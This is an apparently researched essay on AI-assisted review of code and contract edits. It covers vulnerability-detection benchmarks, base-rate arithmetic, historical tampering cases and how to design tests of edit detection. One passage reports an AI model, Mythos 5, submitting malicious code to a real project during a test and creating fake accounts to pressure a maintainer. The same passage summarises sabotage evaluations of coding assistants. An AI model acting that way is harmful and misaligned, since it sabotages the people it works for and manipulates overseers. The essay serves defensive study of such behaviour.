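When GPT-4.1 saw one function at a time, it scored not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When it saw both versions, it labelled exactly one of them vulnerable in 98% of pairs, so it was in effect choosing between two candidates, and guessing would be right half the time.

Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, which helps separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model. Its two releases got 81.7% and 72.5% of pairs right in *TREAT*. A model of the same name got 17% right when Cichoń and Dmitruk showed it the versions separately. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since the prompts and the samples of pairs also differed, but those differences seem unlikely to account for a gap of more than 50 points. The best explanation is that the model could compare the two versions in *TREAT* but had to review each one alone in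 the other study.

Seeing both versions did not help every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro still flagged both versions as flawed in most pairs, and Llama 3.3 70B cleared both. The older GPT-3.5 got 13.0% of pairs right and labeled 47.9% the wrong way around, so it flagged the repaired version more often than the flawed one.

The 90.8% may also overstate how well GPT-4.1 understands security. If the pairs in *TREAT* resemble the pooled set, always calling the longer version safe would be almost as accurate. A model could do well by recognising which version looks like a repair, without working out how an attacker could exploit the other. That skill would still help a reviewer notice a deleted length check, but it would be less useful against an edit that introduces a flaw by adding code.

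### Are the pairs a fair test?

Some of the labels are wrong. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a 2023 study by Croft and colleagues that found that 20% to 71% of the labels in earlier collections of vulnerable code were inaccurate. A repaired function can also contain a second flaw that nobody has found yet, and a model that flags the function both before and after the repair would then be right.

But wrong labels can't explain most of the failures. Half of the 1,000 pooled pairs come from flaws that somebody had reproduced by running the program. Even if every pair that Claude Opus 4.8 judged correctly were in that half, it would have got only 35% of them right. The scores were no better on SecLLMHolmes, a collection of pairs that people chose by hand, where the seven models got 6% to 24% right. (It has only 33 pairs.)

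A more serious objection is that many flaws depend on code outside the function. If every part of the program that calls `save_name` has already rejected names longer than 64 characters, the version without the check is safe, at least until someone adds a new call. Risse and colleagues inspected such collections by hand in 2025 and found many functions that were vulnerable only because of how other code called them. No reader could judge those functions from their own code alone, and nobody has measured how well people do on these pairs.

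Cichoń and Dmitruk reply that the probe's success shows that a function's text does contain usable information. I find this only partly convincing. The probe shows that repaired functions tend to look different from vulnerable ones, but the text of a particular function may still not be enough to tell whether it is dangerous.

The test also gives a model less information than a code reviewer has. A reviewer sees which lines changed and can usually open the rest of the project. The low scores therefore apply to a model given a piece of existing code without its history, and they understate what the same model could do in an ordinary code review.

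### Context and the ability to run code

Systems that do more than give a verdict on one function have done better. Cichoń and Dmitruk mention one result far above the others, from a 2026 system by Wang and Huang that got 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs right. It uses several model agents and first writes down how the code is supposed to behave. Duarte and colleagues' system for finding missing permission checks takes a similar approach and got 17 of 30 pairs right. It was tested on different flaws in a different kind of software, so the two results are not directly comparable with each other or with Grok's 25%.

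A model that can run code and has both versions can also test for a change in behaviour by giving them the same inputs and comparing the results. A single difference proves that the behaviour changed, but matching results are much weaker evidence that it didn't, since no one can try every input. In the overheating example, a thousand random readings might never include exactly 90, the only temperature at which `> 90` and `>= 90` differ. A model that reads the changed line first could choose 90 as a test input.

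A compiler, the ordinary software that translates source code into machine instructions, can also settle some cases. If it produces identical instructions from both versions, the edit has no effect. This method had an F1 of only 10% in C in the study by Shu and colleagues, but they counted every pair that failed to compile as an error. Identical instructions are still a good reason to accept that an edit has no effect, though different instructions don't show whether the program's behavior changed.

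A model can find some flaws by running one version of a program, without the original. It could call `save_name` with a 65-character name and use a tool that reports when a program writes outside its own memory. Cichoń and Dmitruk confirmed 133 of their pairs with this kind of tool. SCRBench, *TREAT* and the test by Cichoń and Dmitruk measure only what models can tell from reading, and none includes the strongest models of late 2026. A current agent with a copy of the project and permission to run it should do better at finding flaws like the one in `save_name`.

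Running the code helps less when the program runs without a crash or memory error but follows the wrong rule. If someone has changed `>` to `<` in the overheating program, a test run will show that the machine stops when cool and keeps going when hot. To identify that as a fault, the model needs information about what the machine is for, from a specification, a test, a comment or its general knowledge. It could probably infer the right rule for overheating, but not whether a company meant to discount orders above $500 or below.

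## What does this mean for AI-assisted review when someone may be hiding a change?

Someone who alters a text on purpose can choose an edit that looks ordinary, so the change may be harder to notice than most accidental errors. Deliberate edits are also rare, so a model that flags even a few percent of honest changes will raise far more false alarms than true ones. Models are more useful after software has compared the text with a trusted copy, because they can then explain the effect of each difference.

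### A release and an equals sign

In February 1982 the retailer Dayton-Hudson dismissed John Hand, one of its lawyers, and offered him $38,000 to sign a release giving up any claims against the company. Hand retyped the release, adding an exception for "claims of age discrimination and breach of contract", and both sides signed his version at a meeting. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Hand v. Dayton-Hudson* (Sixth Circuit, 1985), everything else matched the company's draft, including the headings, the punctuation and the model of typewriter.

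Hand then sued for age discrimination and breach of contract. The court found that the alteration was fraud, excused the company for not rereading the document, and restored the original terms. But this took until October 1985, and one of the three judges doubted that Michigan law allowed the court to restore those terms.

A reviewer who saw only Hand's version would have had little reason to object, because the two sides could easily have negotiated such an exception honestly. But Dayton-Hudson had written the original, and anyone who compared the two versions line by line would have found the extra words.

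In 2003, someone tried to put a backdoor into Linux. The intruder apparently broke into a server that held a secondary copy of the source code and added two lines. According to Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, a casual expert reader would have taken them for a harmless error check. But they contained `current->uid = 0`, where a real check would have had `current->uid == 0`.

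In the C programming language, `==` tests whether two values are equal, while `=` sets the first to the second. User ID 0 belongs to the administrator, so any program that made a certain invalid request would have gained full control of the machine.

BitMover's software caught the change because the two copies should have been identical. Every night it compared their checksums, short codes calculated from the files' contents, and emailed the staff if they differed. In *BK2CVS problem*, McVoy (2003) announced the discovery and noted that the new log entries lacked the usual pointer to a recorded change.

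The software found the change within a day, but it took several people to work out what it meant. Larry McVoy, who worked at BitMover, knew which file somebody had altered but did not at first see what the alteration did. The announcement called it "not a big deal". Two other developers then questioned the odd line, and McVoy admitted he had missed the single equals sign.

Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds (2003), wrote that the change could not have moved from the second copy into an official release. McVoy was less sure, because a developer who used that copy could have unknowingly sent in the backdoor along with other work.

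An AI system can also try to insert a harmful change. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, AISI, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it.

Sabotage by AI models seems to be rare. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants in an AI lab and confirmed no case of a model sabotaging safety research. In *Gram* (2026), Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs, in many cases because they were overeager. All 17 simulated scenarios gave the models an incentive for sabotage, so the rate in ordinary work is presumably lower.

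### Ten bad changes in 10,000

Suppose a software project receives 10,000 changes, ten of which are sabotage. A model reviews them all with the rates that Claude Opus 4.8 achieved on single functions in the pair tests described earlier, a hit rate of 71% and a false-alarm rate of 55%:

sabotage flagged = 10 × 0.71 ≈ 7

honest changes flagged = 9,990 × 0.55 ≈ 5,495

A reviewer would have to read about 5,500 flagged changes to find seven cases of sabotage, and would still miss three that the model cleared. A flag raises the chance that a change is sabotage from 0.10% to 0.13%, and a clearance lowers it to 0.06%, so neither verdict helps much.

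A model that flags code less readily helps only a little. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested DeepSeek's chat model on functions from PrimeVul, and their figures work out to a hit rate of 45% and a false-alarm rate of about 27%. The table adds two hypothetical reviewers, one that never misses sabotage and one that rarely raises a false alarm.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Changes flagged | Flags to read per case found |
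|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 55% | about 5,500 | 775 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 45% | 27% | about 2,700 | 600 |
| Invented: misses nothing | 100% | 55% | about 5,500 | 550 |
| Invented: few false alarms | 71% | 1% | about 107 | 15 |

When sabotage is rare, a low false-alarm rate matters more than a high hit rate. Even with a perfect hit rate, reviewers would have to read 550 flags for each real case. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would leave 107 flags in total, which one person could read. Seven of those flags would still be real cases, though three other real cases would be missed.

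Letting the model reason first may not lower the false-alarm rate. In tests by Liu and Gao, a DeepSeek model that reasoned before answering flagged 78% of the vulnerable functions but also 64% of the repaired ones. It flagged functions more often than the chat model did but was no better at telling the two versions apart.

All these rates come from models that judged single functions without seeing which lines had changed, so they only illustrate the arithmetic. The false-alarm rates come from functions in which a security flaw had just been fixed, and a model would probably flag far fewer routine changes, such as a corrected spelling in a menu. But the hit rates come from honest mistakes, and a saboteur would try to pick something that reviewers overlook.

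### How often do reviewers find deliberate changes?

There is little direct evidence on how well models detect sabotage. In one experiment, Anthropic had an automated agent audit AI models, three of which were saboteurs. The agent exposed only one on its own. A person exposed the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. This result supports using a model to decide what a person reads first. However, the experiment included only three saboteurs, and the agent was auditing models' behaviour rather than looking for edits in a text.

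People miss many deliberate edits too. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three people who had worked as underwriters or loan processors. AI agents had changed the names, addresses and identifying numbers in 47 real financial documents to create 134 forged files for three fictitious loan applicants. The amounts, dates and balances stayed the same. Each reviewer received one applicant's files and had to report any problems, including doubts about authenticity, but did not know the files were forged.

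Only 14 of the 132 judgements (10.6%) contained a concern that traced back to an actual edit. All 14 involved numbers that did not agree or accounts that no longer matched, and the reviewers' success depended on how far apart the conflicting numbers were:

| Where the conflict was | Files judged | Judgements with a concern about an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Within one file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 (6%) |
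| No conflict found | 31 | 0 |

The steep drop between the first two rows suggests that people rarely compare details across documents, which software can do easily. But the rows also covered different types of document, so distance may not be the only reason. The study had only three reviewers, each paid $25 or $30 for more than 40 files, so it is weak evidence of what a bank's own staff would catch. It included no genuine files, so it could not measure a false-alarm rate. Ren and colleagues work for a company that develops products to detect document fraud.

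Programmers seem to do better at finding security flaws in code review, although most of those flaws are probably accidents. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) reports 516 reviews that caught a security defect in Chromium OS, an open-source operating system, and 239 defects that escaped review. If those were all the defects, reviewers would have caught about two-thirds of them. But the true rate is unknown, because some escaped defects may remain undiscovered, and the researchers' keyword search may have missed some that reviewers caught.

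The order in which reviewers see the files also matters. In the experiment in *First Come First Served* (2022), programmers reviewed code with two planted defects in different files. They were less likely to find one of the defects when its file came last, while the results for the other were inconclusive. Someone reading a long list of changes should therefore start with those that could do the most damage.

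### A procedure for reviewing changes

Someone who suspects tampering could use the following procedure:

1. Keep a copy of the last agreed version where nobody who might tamper with the text can alter it.
2. Have software list every difference between that copy and the version that people will sign or run.
3. Start a new session with a model and ask it what each difference does, one at a time. Include the full passage in both versions and any other passage that depends on it.
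4. If the text is code, run both versions on an isolated machine, with inputs chosen to reach the changed lines.
5. Check what the model and any other tools report against the text, including reports that something is safe.
6. Have a person who knows what was agreed read every change that affects money, rights or access, even if the model considers it harmless.

The evidence for these measures is uneven, and none of the experiments in this section tested them together.

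### The trusted copy and the comparison

The Linux case is good evidence for keeping a trusted copy. The intruder could alter the public copy but not the one inside BitMover. The two should have been identical, so any difference was a reason to investigate. Comparing copies avoids most of the base-rate problem because it does not depend on how suspicious the text looks, though it can still raise a false alarm if the copying goes wrong. McVoy spent part of that day checking that BitMover's own export software had not caused the difference.

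Contracts are harder because drafts are supposed to change during negotiations. A comparison shows where to look, but somebody still has to find out whether both sides agreed to each change. One possible way to make this easier, modeled on Linux's log entries, is to link every change to a record of who approved it. A reviewer could then start with the changes that have no record, however harmless they look.

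The reviewer should run the comparison on the file to be signed rather than trust the other side's list of changes. Dayton-Hudson had its own draft, but nobody compared it with the document Hand brought to the meeting. If no trusted copy exists, a better model can't always make up for the lack of one, as with the storage lease.

### One question per change

Asking about each change separately could help because a model may overlook one of several changes, or be distracted by harmless ones from the one that matters. The evidence is mostly indirect. Checking facts one by one helped models find what was missing from doctors' notes, but asking about one type of error at a time in financial documents also produced many more false alarms.

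The wording of the question may therefore matter as much as the number of questions. A model asked "Is this change suspicious?" has to detect a rare event, and the arithmetic above shows how unreliable that can be. A reviewer could instead ask "What can each party do under the new wording that it could not do before?" and compare the answer with what the parties agreed. For Hand's release, a correct answer would have been that Hand could still sue for age discrimination and breach of contract. The model would not have needed to suspect fraud, because anyone at Dayton-Hudson who knew about the offer would have seen that the release did not match it.

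### Running the code

A project's existing tests might easily have missed the Linux backdoor. The added lines gave administrator rights to a program only if it made a request that the documentation forbade, and most tests check that valid requests work. Someone who had read the new lines could have written a test that made the forbidden request and checked whether the user ID had changed. A reviewer should therefore use a model to propose test inputs that run the changed lines, and should not treat passing the project's usual tests as proof that the change is safe.

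### Models trust reassuring reports

Many review systems give a model the output of other software, such as a static analyser, which inspects code without running it. Liu and Gao tested how models respond when such reports are wrong. They gave models pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, along with notes about the operations in the code. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that a vulnerable function had a safety check, or false alarms that a repaired function lacked a check or had one that did not protect it. A model could have identified the false notes by reading the function.

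The table compares each kind of false note with true notes about the same operations.

| Model | Vulnerable functions found: true notes | Vulnerable functions found: false assurance | Repaired functions cleared: true notes | Repaired functions cleared: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chat model | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
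| Qwen Plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

(The figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro come from fewer than 30 functions of each kind, so they are imprecise.)

False assurances made some of the four models miss real flaws. False alarms made none of them less accurate and made some more accurate. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models, and false assurances significantly lowered the hit rate of four of these, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms again made none significantly less accurate.

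The models' written answers suggest why. A model usually looked for a check and found it when a note claimed the check was missing, but often repeated the claim and moved on when a note claimed the check was present. DeepSeek's chat model disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but may have disputed as few as 28% of the false assurances.

The model could usually have exposed the false assurances by verifying their claims. When the researchers asked it only to verify each claim against the code, it rejected 76% of the claims in false assurances and 79% of those in false alarms. It was somewhat worse at rejecting every false assurance about a function than every false alarm, perhaps because it is harder to confirm that a check is missing than to find one that exists.

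Telling the model to be careful did not work reliably. A prompt that presented the assurances as claims to verify raised the chat model's hit rate under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On a new set of functions, the rate rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Checking each claim in a separate request worked better. The researchers then gave the results, including a list of the claims that the code contradicted, to the model reviewing the function. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised the chat model's hit rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. Qwen Plus's hit rate rose from 78% to 84%, which could also be due to chance.

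The study covers only C and C++ functions. All the models came from Chinese developers, and most answered without extended reasoning. In a contract, the equivalent of a false assurance would be a note such as "liability terms unchanged". Until someone tests how such notes affect models' reviews, a cautious reviewer would give the model the old and new liability clauses instead of the note.

In this study, giving two DeepSeek models all the analyser's true findings as notes changed their accuracy by only about two percentage points. A list from `diff` is more useful than such notes because it shows the exact words that changed and leaves the model to work out what they mean.

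### A fresh session

When a model reviews its own work in the same conversation, it may defend its earlier choices. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a new session helps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and each received five planted errors. One error changed a 5 to a 6, so that a program counted Saturdays as business days. The same model then looked for the errors in several ways:

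| Review | Hit rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, with the text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| New session, with the original request as well | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| First review in the original session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Second review in the original session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

A review in a new session did better than a second review in the original session, but not clearly better than a first review there. An earlier version of Song's paper claimed that it beat the first review too. Song withdrew that claim after discovering that 92% of the error descriptions in one run also appeared word for word in the program that wrote the results files, so nobody could confirm that they were the model's own output. The reviews also differed in language, since the model reviewed the Korean texts in English in the new sessions and in Korean in the original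 ones.

A new session is still worth using because it takes little effort. It also leaves out any earlier explanation of why a change is harmless, which matters if the person or model that gave it is hiding something. Song did not test misleading explanations, but the results on false assurances suggest that they might mislead a model. A comparison with a trusted copy is still necessary because even the best of these reviews missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

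### Checking what the reviewer reports

A model should quote the words behind each finding so that software can search for them in the text. As described earlier, a simple search would have exposed the errors that Gemini 3.0 Pro invented in research papers.

Some findings also need to be checked against a trusted copy. In the study of loan documents, reviewers thought that transactions on some savings statements looked cropped or edited, or that the backgrounds looked inconsistent. The features they described were on the page, but the genuine statements had the same shading and layout. The reviewers were right that somebody had altered these files, because the account numbers disagreed, but the visual features were not evidence of it. A bank that relied on such signs would also reject genuine statements.

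When a model reports that nothing is wrong, the reviewer has no quotation to search for. The reviewer can make such a report easier to check by numbering the differences that `diff` lists and requiring the model to quote and answer for each one separately. Software can then confirm that the model answered for every number and quoted the right passage each time. This check reveals any change the model skipped, but it doesn't show whether the answers are correct.

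## How should a test of this ability be built?

A company that wants to use this procedure must test how often its model describes a change correctly. Most of the work in building such a test is preventing models from scoring well without understanding the text, such as by flagging every change or always picking the shorter version.

### Writing the edits

A test edit has to change the document's meaning, read naturally and not stand out by its length or style. Researchers can generate edits with templates or language models, or take them from real amendments.

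A template makes a fixed swap, such as "shall" for "may", so the researcher knows exactly what changed. But the swap can produce bad grammar, so Baral ran LEXFLIP through an automatic check that flagged none of 400 unaltered statute sentences. LEXFLIP uses only 12 rules, and Baral acknowledges that a developer could tune a system to such edits without making it better at law in general.

Models write more varied edits, but they don't always do what the prompt asked. Chen and colleagues had a model write 288 edits meant to make a scientific claim stronger or broader. Human annotators confirmed 246 of them, including only 26 of the 45 meant to restate a single observation as a general rule. The model that writes the edits may also have the same weaknesses as the model being tested. In CLAUSE, Roy Choudhury and colleagues tested the same two Gemini models that had written and screened the edits.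 Chen and colleagues used three unrelated families of models to write the edits, check them and take the test.

Real amendments are the most natural source of test edits, and they include harmless changes as well as changes in meaning. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of legal questions built on Thai statutes, has 759 questions that depend on amended sections, and for 331 of them the amendment changed only the wording. Contract revisions are harder to get because companies seldom publish their drafts. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) had only 24 labelled revisions, covering two clauses. People making ordinary amendments rarely try to hide anything, so these edits suit a test of routine review better than a test for tampering.

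Before testing any model, designers should check whether surface features such as length reveal which documents were altered. RewardBench, a test for models that score chatbot answers, was built with better answers no longer than worse ones, to stop length from revealing which was better. Chen and colleagues found that this reversed the clue, since choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. Designers can check for such clues by training a small classifier on length, punctuation and formatting alone. If it can tell altered contracts from sound ones much more than half the time, the edits need rewriting.

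### A harmless twin for every edit

If a test contains only reversing edits, a model that reports a change of meaning every time scores 100%. GPT-4 behaved much like this on the Java programs described earlier. To identify such a model, a test needs to pair every reversing edit with a control, an equally small edit to the same clause that preserves its meaning.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how much a control can alter a conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to 919 medical exam questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. The difference could be due to chance, but without the paraphrases, the 14.9% would have looked like gender bias.

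The size of the control paraphrase also matters, because larger paraphrases can change more answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave advice on 100 clinical cases, including whether the patient could manage at home. That advice changed in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore matched the size of each paraphrase to the edit it controlled for. They used this method to recheck an earlier study of how a patient's gender and writing style affect medical advice. Only 5 of 120 comparisons showed a significantly larger effect than the paraphrases did, and none of the five involved gender. The method can still find real effects, since swapping the gender changed 87% of the same model's answers to "Is this patient male?"

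Baral cites *Compared to What?* in saying that the next version of LEXFLIP should include such a control.

Linguists have long compared words that differ by a single sound, and Gardner, Basmova and colleagues developed a similar approach for language models in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). They worried that models were passing tests by picking up accidental patterns in the questions, so they had experts edit existing test items by hand, just enough to change the right answer. An item and its edited versions formed a "contrast set", and a model got credit for the set only if it answered every version correctly. On DROP, a reading test, a leading model at the time scored 79.9 on the original questions and 54.2 on the edited ones, and it got 39.0% of the sets entirely right. In the four collections where Gardner and colleagues tested people, they did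 nearly as well on the edited items as on the originals.

A contrast set, which pairs each document with a slightly edited version that reverses its meaning, can be enough when the model is shown one version at a time, provided the edited version doesn't read oddly. When the model is shown both versions, it could pass by flagging every difference, so the test must also include harmless changes.

Harmless edits are harder to write than harmful ones. Chen and colleagues produced 190 harmless edits but kept only 96. Nearly all the rejected edits added words. The model had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something new. A program that searched for such phrases removed most of them, but the annotators still disagreed about whether extra description changes a claim, so the researchers dropped all 92 edits that added words. They kept 96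 of the 98 that changed only formatting, style or word order.

A control can also target a particular shortcut. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. One control cited the same standard but asked about a date before the replacement, so the citation was correct. In a pilot, this exposed a model that flagged almost every citation of an old standard, whatever date the question asked about. Another control cited an older standard that a newer one had updated without replacing. This control was weaker than intended because replacements repeat most of the older standard's summary and updates don't. The researchers noticed this difference only after running the test.

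### Certifying the labels

Someone has to check that each reversing edit changes the meaning and that each control does not. Model judges are the cheap option, and *Decodability Is Not Validity* tested how reliable they are. Two judges screened product-review edits that were supposed to leave the reviewer's opinion unchanged. The researcher then took edits that both judges had accepted, planted a known error in each, and asked the judges again. The table shows how often they still accepted the edit, for reviews in which the original edit had added or removed a negation. Each row covers 50 edits.

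| Planted error | Qwen3.8-27B accepted | gpt-oss-120b accepted | Both accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 98% | 86% |
| Opinion reversed | 8% | 14% | 6% |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 18% | 68% | 16% |
| Words garbled | 12% | 32% | 10% |
| Minor fact changed | 76% | 88% | 70% |

The judges rejected most outright reversals, but one accepted two-thirds of the changes in strength. The screening rule allowed minor changes of meaning, so the result in the last row is partly by design. But in a contract, a "minor fact" could be the number of days a customer has to pay.

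Keeping only the edits that two judges both accept is a useful first filter. On restaurant reviews with human labels, this raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94%, but it also threw out half of the correct ones. The remaining 6% of wrong labels is still too many for a test meant to show that a model misses fewer than 5% of edits.

A single input on which two versions of a program behave differently proves that an edit changed what the program does. Contracts can't be run, so lawyers have to confirm that an edit changed the meaning, except perhaps for the most obvious swaps. Asking them for a score is unreliable. Baral reports that when five law students rated how well simplified insurance clauses preserved the legal meaning, their ratings of the same clause spanned at least six points on a ten-point scale in 63% of cases.

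A better method, borrowed from code, is to ask two lawyers, working separately, to name a realistic situation in which the two versions give someone different rights or duties. If both can, the edit counts as reversing the meaning. If neither can, the edit can serve as a control. If only one can, the designers should drop it.

If the model sees only one version of the contract, the test also needs to label whether anything else in the contract conflicts with the altered clause. Alharbi left the contradicting evidence in each research paper and checked that every planted error was detectable. Without that check, a model could miss an error either because it is weak or because the document doesn't contain enough evidence to reveal the error.

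### The wording of the request

A lawyer might ask a model to review a contract, to look for errors in it, or to say whether the liability cap still excludes gross negligence. These requests measure different abilities, because an open request also tests whether the model checks for the problem without being told where to look.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) shows how large the effect can be. The researchers took written explanations of moral judgements about pictures and removed a necessary step, contradicted an earlier step or invented a detail. A model judge then checked the explanations under three prompts.

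| Prompt | Missing steps found | Contradictions found | Invented details found | Sound explanations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether there is a factual or logical error | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Defines the three types of error | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Also asks whether a necessary step is missing | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

For missing steps, the net score rises from 11 to 59 when the prompt includes the definitions, then falls to 40 when the prompt points at the omission. A test that reported only the hit rate would give first place to the prompt that points at the omission. The most useful prompt for a test is therefore the one users will send, and someone who doesn't suspect a missing exception won't ask about it.

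The prompt also shouldn't reveal how many errors there are. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, had six models proofread 123 passages with three to seven errors each. When the number stated in the prompt rose from two below the true count to two above it, the four GPT and Claude models reported between 3.3 and 3.7 more errors. Telling GPT-5.4 the true number raised its score for reporting the right count from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for finding the right errors stayed near 0.20. In one passage, GPT-4o found a single real error when it wasn't given a count, but when told there were six, it reported the same error and five invented ones.

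Other material in the prompt can matter just as much. In the test by Shah and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations when given only the two standards, but just one when the prompt also contained a register that wrongly listed the older standard as in force. Shah and colleagues counted a catch only if the model gave the right reason. This rule is worth copying because a model can flag a faulty text for something harmless.

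A test also has to say whether the model had the original, because a score that mixes comparison and single-version review describes neither.

### How many contracts?

A model that catches all 300 altered texts in a test may still have a true miss rate above zero. If its miss rate is p, its chance of catching all 300 is (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. A perfect score on 300 texts therefore rules out only miss rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence.

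Most models will miss some edits. To estimate a hit rate of about 95% to within 2 percentage points, again with 95% confidence, a test needs this many altered texts:

1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.02² ≈ 456

A test needs about as many harmless edits as meaning-reversing ones, or its estimate of the false-alarm rate will be very imprecise. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), one judge flagged one of six harmless edits to legal questions, a rate of 17% with a 95% confidence interval that reaches 56%.

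The arithmetic assumes that the texts are independent. Ten edits to one contract provide less information than one edit to each of ten contracts, because a model that misreads the contract may miss all ten. Results for each kind of edit are also less precise than the overall result. If 456 edits are split evenly among seven kinds, each kind has about 65, and a hit rate of 95% for one kind is uncertain by about 5 points either way.

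### Edits chosen to slip through

A random sample of edits measures a model's average performance, but someone hiding a change can choose which edit to make. Suppose a model catches 99% of six kinds of edit but only 50% of edits that swap the parties. If all seven kinds are equally common in the test, the model's hit rate is 92%, but it would be only 50% against someone who always swaps the parties.

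An attacker with access to the same model can also try edits until the model misses one. If it misses 5% of edits and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of finding at least one that it misses, and 60 attempts give 95%. The attack works only if the model misses that edit again when the victim runs it, but errors often recur, as Claude Opus 4.6's did on the invented spacecraft law.

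Gardner and colleagues advise against consulting a model while writing edits, because the test would then reflect that model's quirks. This is good advice for comparing models, but an attacker will look for those quirks. A company worried about tampering therefore needs a second test in which people try to defeat the particular model and prompt it plans to use. Even this test can only reveal weaknesses, not prove that there are none, as Gardner and colleagues say of contrast sets.

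### A specification for a contract test

The following test would suit a company that wants a model to compare versions of commercial contracts. It needs 550 contracts written after the model's training data ends, so that the model cannot have memorised the originals. The main test uses 490 of them, with one clause from each and 70 contracts for each of seven kinds of edit. Every clause gets a reversing edit and, in a separate copy, a control. The machine contract from the start provides most of the examples:

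| Kind of edit | Reversing edit | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "is liable" becomes "is not liable" | "is liable" becomes "shall be liable" |
| Modal verb | "shall repair" becomes "may repair" | "shall repair" becomes "must repair" |
| Quantifier | "all defects" becomes "some defects" | "all defects" becomes "every defect" |
| Exception clause | "unless the Customer caused the defect" disappears | A redundant phrase of similar length disappears, such as "in accordance with the terms hereof" |
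| Connective | "and pay" becomes "or pay" | "and pay" becomes "and shall pay" |
| Party | "the Customer caused the defect" becomes "the Supplier caused the defect" | "the Customer caused the defect" becomes "the Customer caused that defect" |
| Amount | "$5,000" becomes "$500" | "$5,000" becomes "$5,000.00" |

Two lawyers certify every edit and control as described above, and the designers replace any on which they disagree.

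In comparison review, the model receives both versions of the clause with the rest of the contract and describes how the new wording changes what each party may or must do. In single-version review, it receives one copy of the contract and one of three requests: an open review, a search for errors, or a question about the clause. Each request runs in a new session, for a total of 980 comparisons and 2,940 single-version reviews.

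The model scores a hit only if it quotes the altered words and correctly says who gains or loses what. On a control, any claim that the clause's legal force changed or that its wording is wrong counts as a false alarm. The report gives the hit rate, false-alarm rate, net score and pair-correct rate for every condition and kind of edit, with confidence intervals. It also gives the scores of a program that flags every difference.

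To pass the comparison test, the model must miss no more than 16 of the 490 reversing edits and raise no more than 16 false alarms on the 490 controls. The company can then be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 5%, and equally confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 5%. A model with a true miss rate of 2% would meet the limit on misses about 98% of the time, and one with a rate of 4% about a quarter of the time. The model must also have no more than five misses in the 70 contracts for each kind of edit, which would suggest that its true miss rate for each kind is below about 15%.

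At a 5% false-alarm rate, a contract with 40 harmless changes would get two needless flags, which a lawyer can easily check. A project that screens 10,000 changes would need a rate below 1%, and its model could raise no more than one false alarm on the 490 controls.

Lawyers attack the model on the other 60 contracts. They get 20 attempts on each contract to find a reversing edit that the model misses in comparison review, and a second lawyer confirms that the edit reverses the clause. The model passes only if they never succeed, which would suggest that such attacks succeed on fewer than about 5% of contracts. This is much harder than the main test, because a model that misses 2% of edits at random would fail on about a third of the contracts within 20 attempts.

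Single-version review has no pass mark because some altered contracts, like the storage lease, contain no evidence of the change. The company should use the net score on contracts where the lawyers found that the edit conflicts with another clause, the law or normal practice. On the remaining contracts, the net score should be close to zero. If it is much higher, the edits probably contain clues that the text was changed, and the designers need to rewrite them before trusting any of the other single-version results.
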